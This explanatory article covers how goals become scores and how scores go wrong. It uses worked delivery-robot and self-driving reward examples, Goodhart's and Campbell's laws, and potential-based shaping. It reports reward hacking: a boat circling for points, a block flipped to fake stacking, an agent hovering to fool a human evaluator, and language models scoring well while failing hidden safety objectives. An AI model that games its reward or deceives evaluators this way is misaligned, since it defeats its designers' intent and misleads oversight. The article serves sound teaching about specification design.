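# Objective functions as feedback signals: how goals become scores, and how simple scoring rules go wrong

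## What an objective function is and how its score teaches an agent

An objective function is a rule that turns observations of behaviour into a single number, the score, which represents how well the behaviour met a goal. Engineers use objective functions to train machine learning systems, which are programs that learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. During training, the program changes in whatever way improves its score. Institutions do something similar to people when they turn exam answers or crime reports into figures and act on them. The word "agent" covers both the program and the people, since both act and change how they act in response to the score. If the score follows the goal closely, an agent that improves its score also serves the goal. Often the score matches the goal only partly, so an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

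### From a goal to a number

A parent who wants a child to keep a tidy bedroom has a goal with several parts: clean clothes in the drawer, toys where the child can find them, and nothing sharp underfoot at night. Nobody can check all of that at a glance, but the parent can count the things on the floor from the doorway. The count is an observable, a quantity that the scoring system can record. The parent counts again after one minute and gives the child one point for each thing that has gone. This rule is the objective function. If the floor held twelve things before and nine after, the score is 3. The score becomes a feedback signal when the child uses it to decide what to do in the next minute.

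The child soon finds that folding a jumper and walking it to the drawer takes most of the minute and earns 1 point, while pushing three things under the bed takes the same time and earns 3. "Things gone from the floor" is a proxy, something observable that stands in for the goal. It was probably a decent proxy before the game, because things mostly left the floor when somebody put them away.

Each step made the score a less accurate measure of the parent's goal. The parent scored only what was visible from the door, so anything out of sight didn't count. The scoring rule then counted a wet towel and a marble the same, and the timer made speed matter, though it was not part of the goal.

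### What goes up and what goes down

Engineers have several names for numbers of this sort. The names mainly indicate whether the number should be maximised or minimised. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats "objective function", "cost function", "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent terms. It describes reward functions as maximised and the other three as minimised, though other writers use "objective function" for either. The difference matters little, because multiplying a loss by minus one turns it into a reward.

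A loss measures error, so training lowers it. Suppose a program must pick out the CAPTCHA tiles that contain a traffic light, and it gives the right answer for one tile a probability of 0.6. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 0.51. Training nudges the program's parameters, the numbers that make up its statistical model, in the direction that reduces the loss. Once the probability of the right answer reaches 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

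A performance metric is the number by which people judge the finished system. Some metrics should rise, such as accuracy, the share of tiles the program gets right, and others should fall, such as the error rate. In the example, accuracy does not change, because with a cut-off of 0.5 the program was already right about this tile at 0.6. A tiny change in the parameters nearly always shifts the loss a little but usually leaves accuracy the same, so the learning algorithm usually can't use accuracy to tell which changes help. Engineers therefore commonly train on a loss and report accuracy. The metric is also a proxy for what the designer wants. Rudner and Toner point out that the designer wants a model that classifies any image correctly, while the metric only measures mistakes on a given set of labelled images.

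In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives an observation and a number called the reward from its environment, and acts again. The online textbook chapter *AI Safety 101* defines a reward function as a map from a situation, or from a situation and an action, to a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The goal of learning is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run of behaviour.

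Many systems discount the return, so that later rewards count for less, and the discount rate can determine which behaviour scores highest. Suppose one run earns rewards of 0, 0 and 5, and another earns 1, 1 and 1. Their plain sums are 5 and 3. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the runs are worth 4.05 and 2.71, so the first still scores higher. If the multiplier is 0.5, they are worth 1.25 and 1.75, and the agent will learn to favour the second run even though the rewards themselves are the same.

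### One update, worked through

Suppose a simple program takes the child's place. It can choose action A (fold and put away), which scores 1, or action B (push under the bed), which scores 3. It stores a number called a preference for each action, and both preferences start at zero. A formula called softmax turns the preferences into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each preference, then dividing each result by their total. Since the preferences start equal, each action starts with a probability of 0.5.

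The program compares every score with a baseline of 2, which is what it would earn on average by choosing at random. A step size of 0.1 keeps each change small. Suppose it chooses B and receives 3. A standard method, the policy-gradient update, then changes the preferences as follows:

New preference for B = 0 + 0.1 × (3 − 2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05

New preference for A = 0 − 0.1 × (3 − 2) × 0.5 = −0.05

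New probability of B = *e*^0.05 / (*e*^0.05 + *e*^−0.05) ≈ 0.525

One score has moved the probability of B from 0.5 to about 0.525. If the program chooses B again, the next update raises it to about 0.549. If the program had chosen A first, it would have received a score of 1, which is below the baseline, and the same arithmetic would have lowered the probability of A and raised that of B, again to 0.525. After thirty or forty updates, the program will typically choose B about nine times in ten.

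Whether a score counts as good depends on the baseline the learner compares it with. With a baseline of zero, choosing A would make A more likely because its score of 1 is positive, and B would become the more likely choice only because its score of 3 is larger.

The program uses the 3 only to calculate "3 − 2". It would have made the same update if it had put three things in their proper places, or if the parent had miscounted. It receives no information about the bed, the drawer or the parent's reasons, so it can't distinguish a point for tidying from a point for hiding things. The arithmetic also doesn't show that the program now wants points, and whether trained agents come to pursue reward itself is a separate question.

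### Search, training and people who know the rule

A score can steer behaviour through selection as well as through training. Suppose a program writes a hundred draft answers, a scorer rates them all, and the user sees only the top one. The program has learned nothing, but the scorer and its mistakes strongly affect what the user sees. If all hundred drafts are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the winning draft's score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. This error grows with the number of drafts. *AI Safety 101* notes more generally that an optimiser searching a space of possible outputs can settle on extreme ones that score high and have unwanted effects.

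The two routes need different repairs. If a search uses a flawed scorer, a better scorer fixes the next answer. Training changes the policy itself, so the program that learned to push things under the bed will keep doing so after the parent stops counting, until somebody retrains it.

People who know a scoring rule in advance can raise their scores without a search program or much trial and error. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model this case. A statistician fits a formula to honest past data and publishes it, and people then alter their own figures before the formula scores them. Suppose the formula gives 2 points per unit of an input, and inflating the input by an amount *a* takes effort equivalent to 2*a*² points. The person's net gain is 2*a* − 2*a*², which is largest at *a* = 0.5, where the score rises by 1 point and the effort is equivalent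 to 0.5 points.

If everyone faces the same costs, everyone inflates by the same amount, and the statistician can make the predictions as good as before by subtracting 1 from every score. But an honest person would then score a point too low, so everyone keeps inflating, at a cost of 0.5 each and with no benefit. Hennessy and Goodhart call this an inefficient equilibrium. When the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate a figure, those with larger true figures inflate by more, so no single subtraction corrects every score. The statistician instead reduces the weight on the input.

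The repair assumes that the statistician knows what manipulation costs, which is a demanding assumption. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by the economists Frankel and Kartik in which differences between people prevent the statistician from removing the bias. Students who write for an automated essay grader are in a similar position to the people in this model, but they may have to guess the formula.

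### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Faults are easier to locate when we separate what a designer wants, what the designer writes down and what the system does. Rudner and Toner illustrate this with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants: the robot carries the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer puts into the system, perhaps a mathematical expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe when the robot runs.

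That expression has no term for the state of the mug. A robot that set the mug down quickly and in the right place, but too hard, would lose no points if the mug cracked. The designers might never notice the omission on paper, but it would show up in the revealed specification if somebody checked the mug.

Some gaps between the intended goal and the design specification take longer to notice. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The company wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but its engineers trained it on the résumés of past hires, so the design specification amounted to high ratings for candidates who resembled those hires. After several months, the engineers found that the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with wording such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how far Amazon used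 the tool in practice.

The ideal specification is the least definite of the three levels, because nobody writes it out. When Rudner and Toner apply the scheme to social media feeds, they have to guess at it, saying that a platform would "presumably" want to keep users engaged without radicalising some of them. People within one company might well disagree about what the ideal is. Rudner and Toner also note that a system that behaved exactly as its designer wished would not necessarily be safe, since the designer may have wished for something harmful.

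### Specification gaming and the boat race

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. An example is a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers. In reinforcement learning, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking.

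The best-known example is from 2016, when Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described an agent that steered a boat in the video game Coast Runners. The agent was supposed to finish the race as fast as possible, but it also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle in a harbour, where it hit the same blocks repeatedly and kept catching fire, instead of finishing the race.

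Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to faulty reward shaping. Designers shape rewards by adding extra reward for behaviour that should lead towards the goal, because an agent that begins with random actions may never reach the goal by chance. But the extra reward can change which policy scores highest. One safe form, potential-based shaping, adds reward for progress and subtracts the same amount when the agent loses ground, so a closed loop earns nothing overall, whereas the green blocks gave reward on every lap.

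Rewards can also go wrong without shaping, because it is easy to leave out a condition. In another experiment, the task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A fuller rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

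Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to the reward rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that for someone testing algorithms, an agent that finds a loophole is even a good sign. A weaker algorithm may miss the loophole and behave more as its designer hoped, so better algorithms need better specifications. Consistent with this concern, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading language models earned high visible reward but did worse on hidden safety objectives in AI Safety Gridworlds, an earlier set of small simulated test worlds. The models did this without training on the tasks, and reinforcement learning did not correct the problem. Simulated worlds this simple are weak evidence about real deployments, but they let researchers measure performance on objectives hidden from the agent.

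Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats "specification gaming," "reward tampering" and several other terms as synonyms or close relatives. Krakovna and colleagues use "reward tampering" only when an agent interferes with the objective itself, for instance by taking over the computer that stores its reward. The boat collected points without changing the scoring rule, so its behavior was not reward tampering in this narrower sense.

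### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The survey traces reward hacking back to Goodhart's law. The Reserve Bank of Australia records the first reference to the law as a paper that Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it to control something. He was referring to regularities that linked the quantity of money to incomes and prices. The abstract of the reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the British experience with a new monetary policy after 1971 as troublesome and at times unhappy.

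*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a banking blog reposted without a signature, describes the background to the law. Each central bank had targeted the measure of money with the steadiest past link to incomes, and by 1975 the links had broken down worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The account also calls the law a throwaway line based on only limited observation. An unsigned repost is a weak source, though nothing in the law's later history makes the story hard to believe.

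Most people know Goodhart's law in another wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to the entry *Goodhart's Law* in FORRT's open scholarship glossary, that sentence comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) adds that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability the year before. Her version is broader than Goodhart's, which concerns what happens to a statistical relationship when an authority tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that people have used the term so broadly that it may be ambiguous, and distinguishes several ways a metric can fail.

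They also note that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made two claims about quantitative social indicators in his work on how to evaluate social programmes. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it should monitor. The second claim goes further than Goodhart's law because it concerns damage to the work as well as to the measurement.

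Campbell's examples, which he admitted were mostly anecdotal, show both effects. Some police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could leave complaints unrecorded, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed, and this made sentencing less just. In Texarkana, private contractors who taught undereducated children were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found that they had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test.

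## A delivery robot scored on what it can record

We can build a score for an imagined delivery robot one term at a time and see which behaviour scores highest after each addition. The robot carries parcels from a depot to nearby addresses during a 480-minute shift. The company that owns it wants customers to get their parcels promptly and undamaged, and the robot to stay out of people's way on the pavement. All the figures are illustrative.

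### The price of a broken parcel

The robot could follow either of two policies. With the careful policy, it takes 12 minutes per delivery, so it delivers 40 parcels in a shift and breaks none. With the hasty policy, it rushes the loading and handover and takes 8 minutes per delivery, so it delivers 60 parcels, but 6 arrive broken. If every delivery earns 10 points, whether or not the parcel is broken, the careful policy scores 400 and the hasty one 600.

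The company might respond by deducting 30 points for each broken parcel, which cancels the reward for three deliveries. The hasty policy still wins by 420 to 400, because its 20 extra deliveries earn 200 points and its six broken parcels lose only 180. The penalty would have to exceed 33.3 points per parcel for the hasty policy to lose.

The penalty determines how many extra deliveries it takes to make up for a broken parcel. With a penalty of 30 points, it takes three. The hasty policy makes 3.3 extra deliveries for each parcel it breaks, so it scores higher.

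A learning robot can also settle on an intermediate speed. Suppose a middling policy delivers 50 parcels and breaks 2. With a penalty of 30, it scores 440 and beats both other policies. Going from 40 deliveries to 50 adds one breakage for every five extra deliveries, which raises the score as long as the penalty is below 50. Going from 50 to 60 adds one breakage for every 2.5 extra deliveries, which raises the score only if the penalty is below 25. A penalty of 35, which seemed large enough when there were only two policies, therefore leaves the robot breaking two parcels a shift.

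Whether that is a fault depends on what a broken parcel costs the company. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which mainly tests published reward functions for cars, proposes a financial currency as the unit of reward. If a delivery earns the company $2 and a broken parcel costs it $9 in refunds and lost business, then with 10 points per delivery, the penalty for a broken parcel should be 45. The middling policy now scores 410, the careful one 400 and the hasty one 330. At those prices the company does slightly better with two broken parcels a shift than with none, so a robot that breaks two isn't gaming the score.

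An enormous penalty can also fail, because even a careful robot would sometimes break something. If the careful policy broke one parcel every two shifts, a penalty above 800 points would push its average score below zero, and the robot would score best by staying in the depot.

### Breakages that nobody reports

The robot can't see inside a box, so the company learns of a breakage only when a customer reports it. If customers report half of the breakages, the hasty policy incurs three penalties a shift on average instead of six. The penalty must then exceed 66.7 points for the careful policy to score higher.

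Suppose the company sets the penalty for each report at 80. The hasty policy now averages 360 and loses, but its score varies from shift to shift. If each of the six customers has an even chance of reporting, then two or fewer report on about a third of shifts, and the hasty policy scores at least 440 on those shifts. A robot that learns from many shifts will average out this variation, though it will learn more slowly than it would from a reliable count.

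Doubling the penalty to make up for missing reports works only if customers are equally likely to report every kind of damage. They may notice a crushed corner but overlook a cracked plate at the bottom of the box. Suppose a different way of loading still breaks six parcels a shift, but only one customer in six reports the damage because it is harder to spot. With a penalty of 80, that policy scores 520. Training would favour loading that causes damage customers overlook, and the company would see complaints fall while just as many parcels broke.

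### What counts as a delivery

The company also needs a rule for when a parcel counts as delivered. Suppose the software records a delivery when the robot has released the parcel and the robot's position reading is within ten metres of the address. A robot can satisfy this rule by dropping every parcel at the garden gate instead of taking it to the door. Skipping the path and the wait at the door cuts each trip to 6 minutes, so the robot records 80 deliveries and scores 800 points. The score would be the same if it rained on all 80 parcels or if passers-by took them. The penalty for breakages doesn't apply, because the parcels are intact when the robot leaves them.

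A smaller radius would exclude the gate, but position readings have errors. If the company set the radius at three metres and a quarter of the readings taken at the door fell outside it, the careful policy would lose credit for ten of its 40 deliveries and score 300. The company could instead ask the customer to type in a code. This would record something much closer to what the company wants, but the robot would have to wait for people to come to the door, and it would score nothing when they were out. If the robot could decline orders, it would score best by serving people who are usually at home.

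A person could judge the delivery from a photograph of the doorstep, but people make mistakes too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent trained on human evaluations to grasp an object. It instead hovered between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluator.

### People on the pavement

So far the score has no term for pedestrians. Suppose the careful policy stops to let people pass, and another policy is identical except that it keeps going and makes them step aside. If this saves a minute per trip, the robot completes 43 deliveries in the shift instead of 40 and scores 430 instead of 400. At three people a trip, it makes 129 people step aside without losing any points.

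Knox and colleagues observe that any outcome a reward function leaves out has no effect on the score. But giving way takes time, and delay lowers the robot's score, so training will push it towards the ruder policy even though no part of the score rewards rudeness. Researchers have proved general theorems about incomplete scores, but arithmetic is enough to show the problem in this case.

A small penalty, anything above 0.23 points for each person the robot forces aside, would make the polite policy score higher again. The hard part is recording when someone is forced aside. A camera could count the people who come within a metre of the robot, but that count would also rise when the robot waited politely at a busy crossing, and it would miss anyone who saw the robot coming and crossed the road early.

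Somebody also has to decide how much each person's inconvenience matters. Knox and colleagues include nearby pedestrians and residents among a self-driving car's stakeholders, and note that the weight given to each group will differ between vehicles and places. A company that builds its score from its own records can easily leave out pedestrians because, unlike a customer who can ask for a refund on a broken parcel, they have no order to complain about.

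### Points for getting closer

An untrained robot will hardly ever reach an address by chance, so its designer might use reward shaping, adding 0.1 points for every metre the robot gets closer to the address on its parcel. In this version, the robot loses no points when it moves away.

If every address is 60 metres from the depot, the extra reward is 6 points a trip, so a delivery to the door now earns 16 points. With this change alone, the penalty for a broken parcel must exceed 53.3 points, instead of 33.3, for the careful policy to outscore the hasty one.

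The robot can also earn the extra reward without delivering anything. It can drive in a narrow 20-metre loop, ten metres towards the address and ten metres back. At 1 metre a second, a lap takes 20 seconds and earns 1 point. In a 480-minute shift, the robot can drive 1,440 laps and score 1,440 points, compared with 640 for the careful policy, including its extra reward.

The loop wins because a robot making deliveries spends too long standing still. If every policy drives at 1 metre a second, a trip to an address and back earns the extra reward at the same average rate as the loop, 0.05 points a second. But the robot earns nothing while it loads a parcel or waits at a door. In 200 seconds of standing still, it misses out on 10 points, as much as the delivery itself is worth. The careful policy stands still for 600 seconds per delivery. On long routes with little waiting, delivering would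 beat looping, so a designer who tested the robot only on those routes could miss the fault.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted an agent to learn to balance on a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They acknowledged that their reward function rewarded this. If the goal is far away, half a lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle up to 40 metres closer, and the other half takes it back without penalty. They later got the agent to balance and reach the goal.

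The circling agent was following its reward correctly. Klassen (2016) shows this with a simpler problem in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle moves along a row of positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal at the end earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forwards earns 2 points and a move back loses 1. Going forwards and then back therefore earns 1 point each time, and with no discounting and no time limit, enough repetitions will earn more than the 100 points for finishing.

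### Rewarding the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed potential-based shaping, which removes this problem. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, written Φ. For the delivery robot, a state includes its position and the address on the parcel it carries. Suppose the potential is −0.1 times the distance to that address in metres. It is −6 when the robot leaves the depot and 0 when it reaches the door. The shaping reward for a step is the change in potential:

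Shaping reward = Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

If the robot passes through states A, B, C and D, its shaping rewards add up to:

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(D) − Φ(C)) = Φ(D) − Φ(A)

The potentials in the middle cancel, so the sum depends only on where the robot starts and ends. A complete lap adds up to zero because the robot gains 1 point over the ten metres towards the address and loses it over the ten metres back. A trip to the door earns 6 points by any route.

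The formula must also apply when the state changes without the robot moving. When the robot drives back empty, it has no address to approach, so its potential stays at 0. When it picks up the next parcel, its potential drops to −6, so it must lose 6 points. If the designer forgets this deduction, the robot keeps the 6 points from each trip, and a delivery is still worth 16 points instead of 10.

Suppose the designer also sets the potential at the end of the shift to 0. Every policy starts the shift at −6 and ends at 0, so each receives 6 points of shaping in total. The table shows the scores when a delivery earns 10 points, a broken parcel incurs a penalty of 30, customers report every breakage, and the gate is ten metres from the address.

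| Policy | Recorded deliveries | Broken parcels | Score without shaping | Score with 0.1 per metre of approach | Score with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 0 | 400 | 640 | 406 |
| Middling | 50 | 2 | 440 | 740 | 446 |
| Hasty | 60 | 6 | 420 | 780 | 426 |
| Drop at the gate | 80 | 0 | 800 | 1,200 | 806 |
| Drive in a loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,440 | 6 |

With the reward for approach, the loop ranks first and the hasty policy rises above the middling one. Potential-based shaping restores the original order because it adds the same amount to every score.

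If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step, the shaping reward becomes γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). The shaping rewards from a single lap may then add up to slightly more or less than zero, but over an endless run their discounted sum is minus the starting potential, whatever the agent does. Klassen shows that shaping lowers the best return available after each action by the potential of the current state. This reduction is the same for every action in that state, so the best action stays the same.

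A designer can safely multiply every reward by the same positive number or add the change in a potential. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. Rewarding approach alone might still work, as on the long delivery routes, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Another tempting form of shaping gives the robot the potential itself at each step, instead of the change in potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this direct reward shaping. The delivery robot would lose 0.1 points per second for each metre between it and its address. It would lose about 180 points on a 60-metre approach and earn 10 for the delivery. The robot would score highest by delivering the parcel it started with and never collecting another.

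### What potential-based shaping can't fix

The potential affects how quickly an agent learns. Ng and colleagues tested potentials on a grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner and each move succeeded with probability 0.8. Klassen explains that their potential estimated the number of moves still needed as the remaining distance divided by 0.8. The better a potential approximates the agent's expected return from each state, the less the agent has left to learn.

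Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that this kind of shaping acts as a starting guess about future reward. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. If a learner starts with every estimate at 0, the robot's move from 60 metres to 59 earns 0.1 points of shaping reward that the learner had not predicted. With a step size of 0.1, the learner raises its estimate for that move by 0.01.

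Another learner receives no shaping but starts each estimate at the potential of the state. Its estimates at 60 and 59 metres are −6 and −5.9, so the move again looks 0.1 points better than predicted, and this learner also raises its estimate by 0.01. Wiewiora proved that the two learners keep making equal changes as long as they have the same experiences. With nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, they also choose each action with the same probability. A poor potential can therefore make learning very slow, but it does not change which policy is best.

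The same guarantee means that potential-based shaping can't correct a mistake in the underlying reward. In the table, dropping parcels at the gate scores highest by a wide margin both without shaping and with the potential. The theorem preserves the best policy under the reward the designer wrote down, even if that policy leaves 80 parcels out in the rain. Shaping also can't make up for missing reports of breakages or a missing term for pedestrians. A well-chosen potential might even make matters worse, since the robot would learn the gate policy sooner.

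According to Knox and colleagues, the standard advice to designers is to measure outcomes instead of ways to achieve them. Points for getting closer reward one way to achieve a delivery, and the company can keep them separate from the true reward. If it logs both totals, a robot that drives in loops will have a high shaped score and a true score of zero.

### What two delivery companies publish

Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics both run delivery robots on Chicago's pavements. The figures they publish for investors and the public show which outcomes each company chooses to quantify. Nothing indicates that the robots learn from these figures.

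Serve Robotics (2026) listed two operating measures as "key metrics" in its results for the second quarter of 2026. "Daily active robots", the average number of robots performing deliveries, was 792, up from 160 a year earlier. "Daily supply hours", the average number of hours robots are available to deliver, was 9,809. Both figures include the company's indoor robots. In 2025, Serve Robotics described supply hours as time when robots were "ready to accept offers", so a robot waiting for an order adds to the total.

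These measures show the fleet's size and availability. The release gives no delivery count and no figures for damaged orders, collisions or blocked pedestrians. Its financial figures don't track deliveries closely either. Revenue rose 9% on the previous quarter while both key metrics fell slightly, and advertising made up nearly half of food delivery revenue. Three quarters earlier, Serve Robotics (2025) had listed deliveries first in its results, but as a growth rate of 66% over the previous quarter.

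On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, the company's chief executive, Ali Kashani, gave a measure closer to the customer's experience. According to NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, he put the delivery completion rate at 99.9%, meaning that 999 of every thousand deliveries the robots pick up reach the consumer successfully. The rate leaves out orders that no robot picks up, and a trip on which the robot blocks somebody's way still counts as complete if the food arrives. Kashani also said that the robots were 13% faster than in the previous quarter, which is good for customers but could be good or bad for pedestrians, depending on how the robots behave around them.

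The companies have given safety figures after accidents. In March 2026, a Serve robot smashed the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, and a Coco robot did the same at another shelter two days later. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that nobody was hurt in either crash. In The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, said its robots had covered more than a million miles of deliveries and had never before collided with "a structure like this". That claim doesn't cover collisions with people, bicycles or parked cars, whether or not there have been any.

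CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* quotes a statement from Serve that its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident. Josh Robertson, who started a petition against the robots, said that people had reported hundreds of incidents through it. Both claims could be true, because the company counted only serious incidents and the petition included whatever people chose to report. Neither figure gives a reliable rate, since the statement doesn't define "serious" and people who sign a petition against robots aren't a neutral sample. Daniel La Spata, a Chicago alderman quoted in The Spokesman-Review, doubted that there was always an accurate accounting of the robots' impacts and benefits. The programme will not expand in his ward, because most residents who answered a survey opposed it.

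At the end of August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots clogging the pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reports that residents complained about robots causing traffic jams in spaces pedestrians need. ABC7 Los Angeles mentions no collision, and if there was none, the incident would not affect a count of collisions per mile.

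## Reward functions that researchers wrote for cars and care robots

A crash penalty in a self-driving car's reward function works like the delivery robot's penalty for a broken parcel, since it determines how much successful driving makes up for one crash. Knox and colleagues calculated that amount for reward functions that other researchers had published. Their audit, which first appeared in 2021 and then in a journal in 2023, covers 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, so it describes research practice in those years rather than the cars on the road today. They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the papers' authors to fill gaps in the published descriptions.

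### A crash against a parked car

The audit's preference test compares a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anybody would choose the parked car, so a sound reward function should give it the higher return. Knox and colleagues could run the test on nine of the ten functions, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the remaining task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards.

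The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, can score a car that crashes halfway along its route higher than one that stays parked. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress, so halfway along a one-kilometre route the car has earned 500 points, plus 3 for having reached 60 km/h. If the car then crashes, it loses 2 points for leaving its lane and, by Knox and colleagues' estimate, 0.00002 points if the damage is total. It finishes with about 501 points, while the parked car has 0.

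The table gives Knox and colleagues' estimates for four of the functions. Only the one for the intersection puts the crash below staying parked.

| Task | Car stays parked | Car crashes halfway | Car arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, function published with CARLA | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, function with larger crash penalties | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
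| Left turn at an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

Larger penalties don't help much if the points for driving are larger too. The second town-driving function deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle and another 1,000 if the car spends a second in the oncoming lane. But it also adds the car's speed in km/h to the score ten times a second, which comes to 18,000 points over half a kilometre at 60 km/h. Another function in the audit deducts 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time, so a car that never moves loses as much as one that crashes.

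Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, and they left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. The assumed distances matter less than one might expect. At 60 km/h, the second town-driving function gives 36 points a metre, so the car offsets its crash penalty in about 31 metres.

### How many safe trips pay for a crash

A function can pass the preference test and still be far too lenient, because the test only requires a certain crash to score below parking. Real driving carries a small chance of a crash. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate an indifference point, which is the probability of success, *p*, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

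Return for parking = *p* × return for success + (1 − *p*) × return for a crash

Suppose a successful trip is worth 10 points, a crash −100 and staying parked 0. Then 10*p* must equal 100(1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of 0.909, or ten successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 2 km long and the crash comes halfway, the car covers 20 km on the successful trips and 1 km on the last one. Driving and parking therefore score the same at one crash every 21 km, and a car that crashes any less often than that scores better on the road than in its parking space. The general formula is:

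Kilometres per crash = (*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × length of a trip

We can also use the formula to find the penalty needed for a target crash rate. If the designer wants at least 100,000 km between crashes, the car must complete just under 50,000 trips of 2 km for each crash. Since each trip earns 10 points, the penalty must be about 500,000 points. A designer who picks a round number such as 100 because it looks large next to 10 makes the penalty too small by a factor of 5,000.

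Two of the published functions passed the preference test, so Knox and colleagues could work out their indifference points. At the intersection, about five successful turns made up for one crash, or one crash every 110 metres. The other function rewarded a car for driving through a crowd, and about 25 successful trips made up for one crash, or roughly one crash per kilometre. The seven functions that failed the test have no such limit, because even a car that was certain to crash halfway would score higher than a parked one.

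For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They multiplied that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the extra risk from being over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine functions required a crash rate lower than this. The strictest would still score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenage drivers.

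The comparison is rough and depends on trip length. If 20 km trips earned the same points, the function in the worked example would put the limit at one crash every 210 km instead of every 21 km. The trips in the two published tasks were only about 20 and 40 metres long, so their figures look worse than they would for a full journey. But even for trips that short, few people would get into a car that crashed once in every 26 trips.

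### The learner that stays parked

A practical reason to keep crash penalties small is that an untrained car crashes constantly. With a heavy penalty, it may learn that the best policy is not to move, and then it never gets the practice it needs. Under the penalty of 500,000 points, a car that has learned to crash only once in 1,000 trips would still average about −490 points a trip, compared with 0 for staying parked. That score would be correct, because such a car shouldn't be on the road, but it would give the car no reason to keep practising.

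Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can deal with this without changing what counts as good driving. The car could start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Or the designer could fix the true penalty at the right level, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the car improves. The leniency is then a temporary form of reward shaping. A permanently low penalty suits the car at only one stage of training and becomes too lenient as the car gets better.

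This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They leave it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward function that passes their checks.

### The other checks

The audit contains eight checks. A reward function has a definite fault if it fails the preference test, has an unacceptable indifference point, uses an unsafe form of reward shaping, or contains a loophole that the agent can learn. To look for a loophole, the designer takes a run with some undesirable habit, imagines the same run without it, and compares the two returns.

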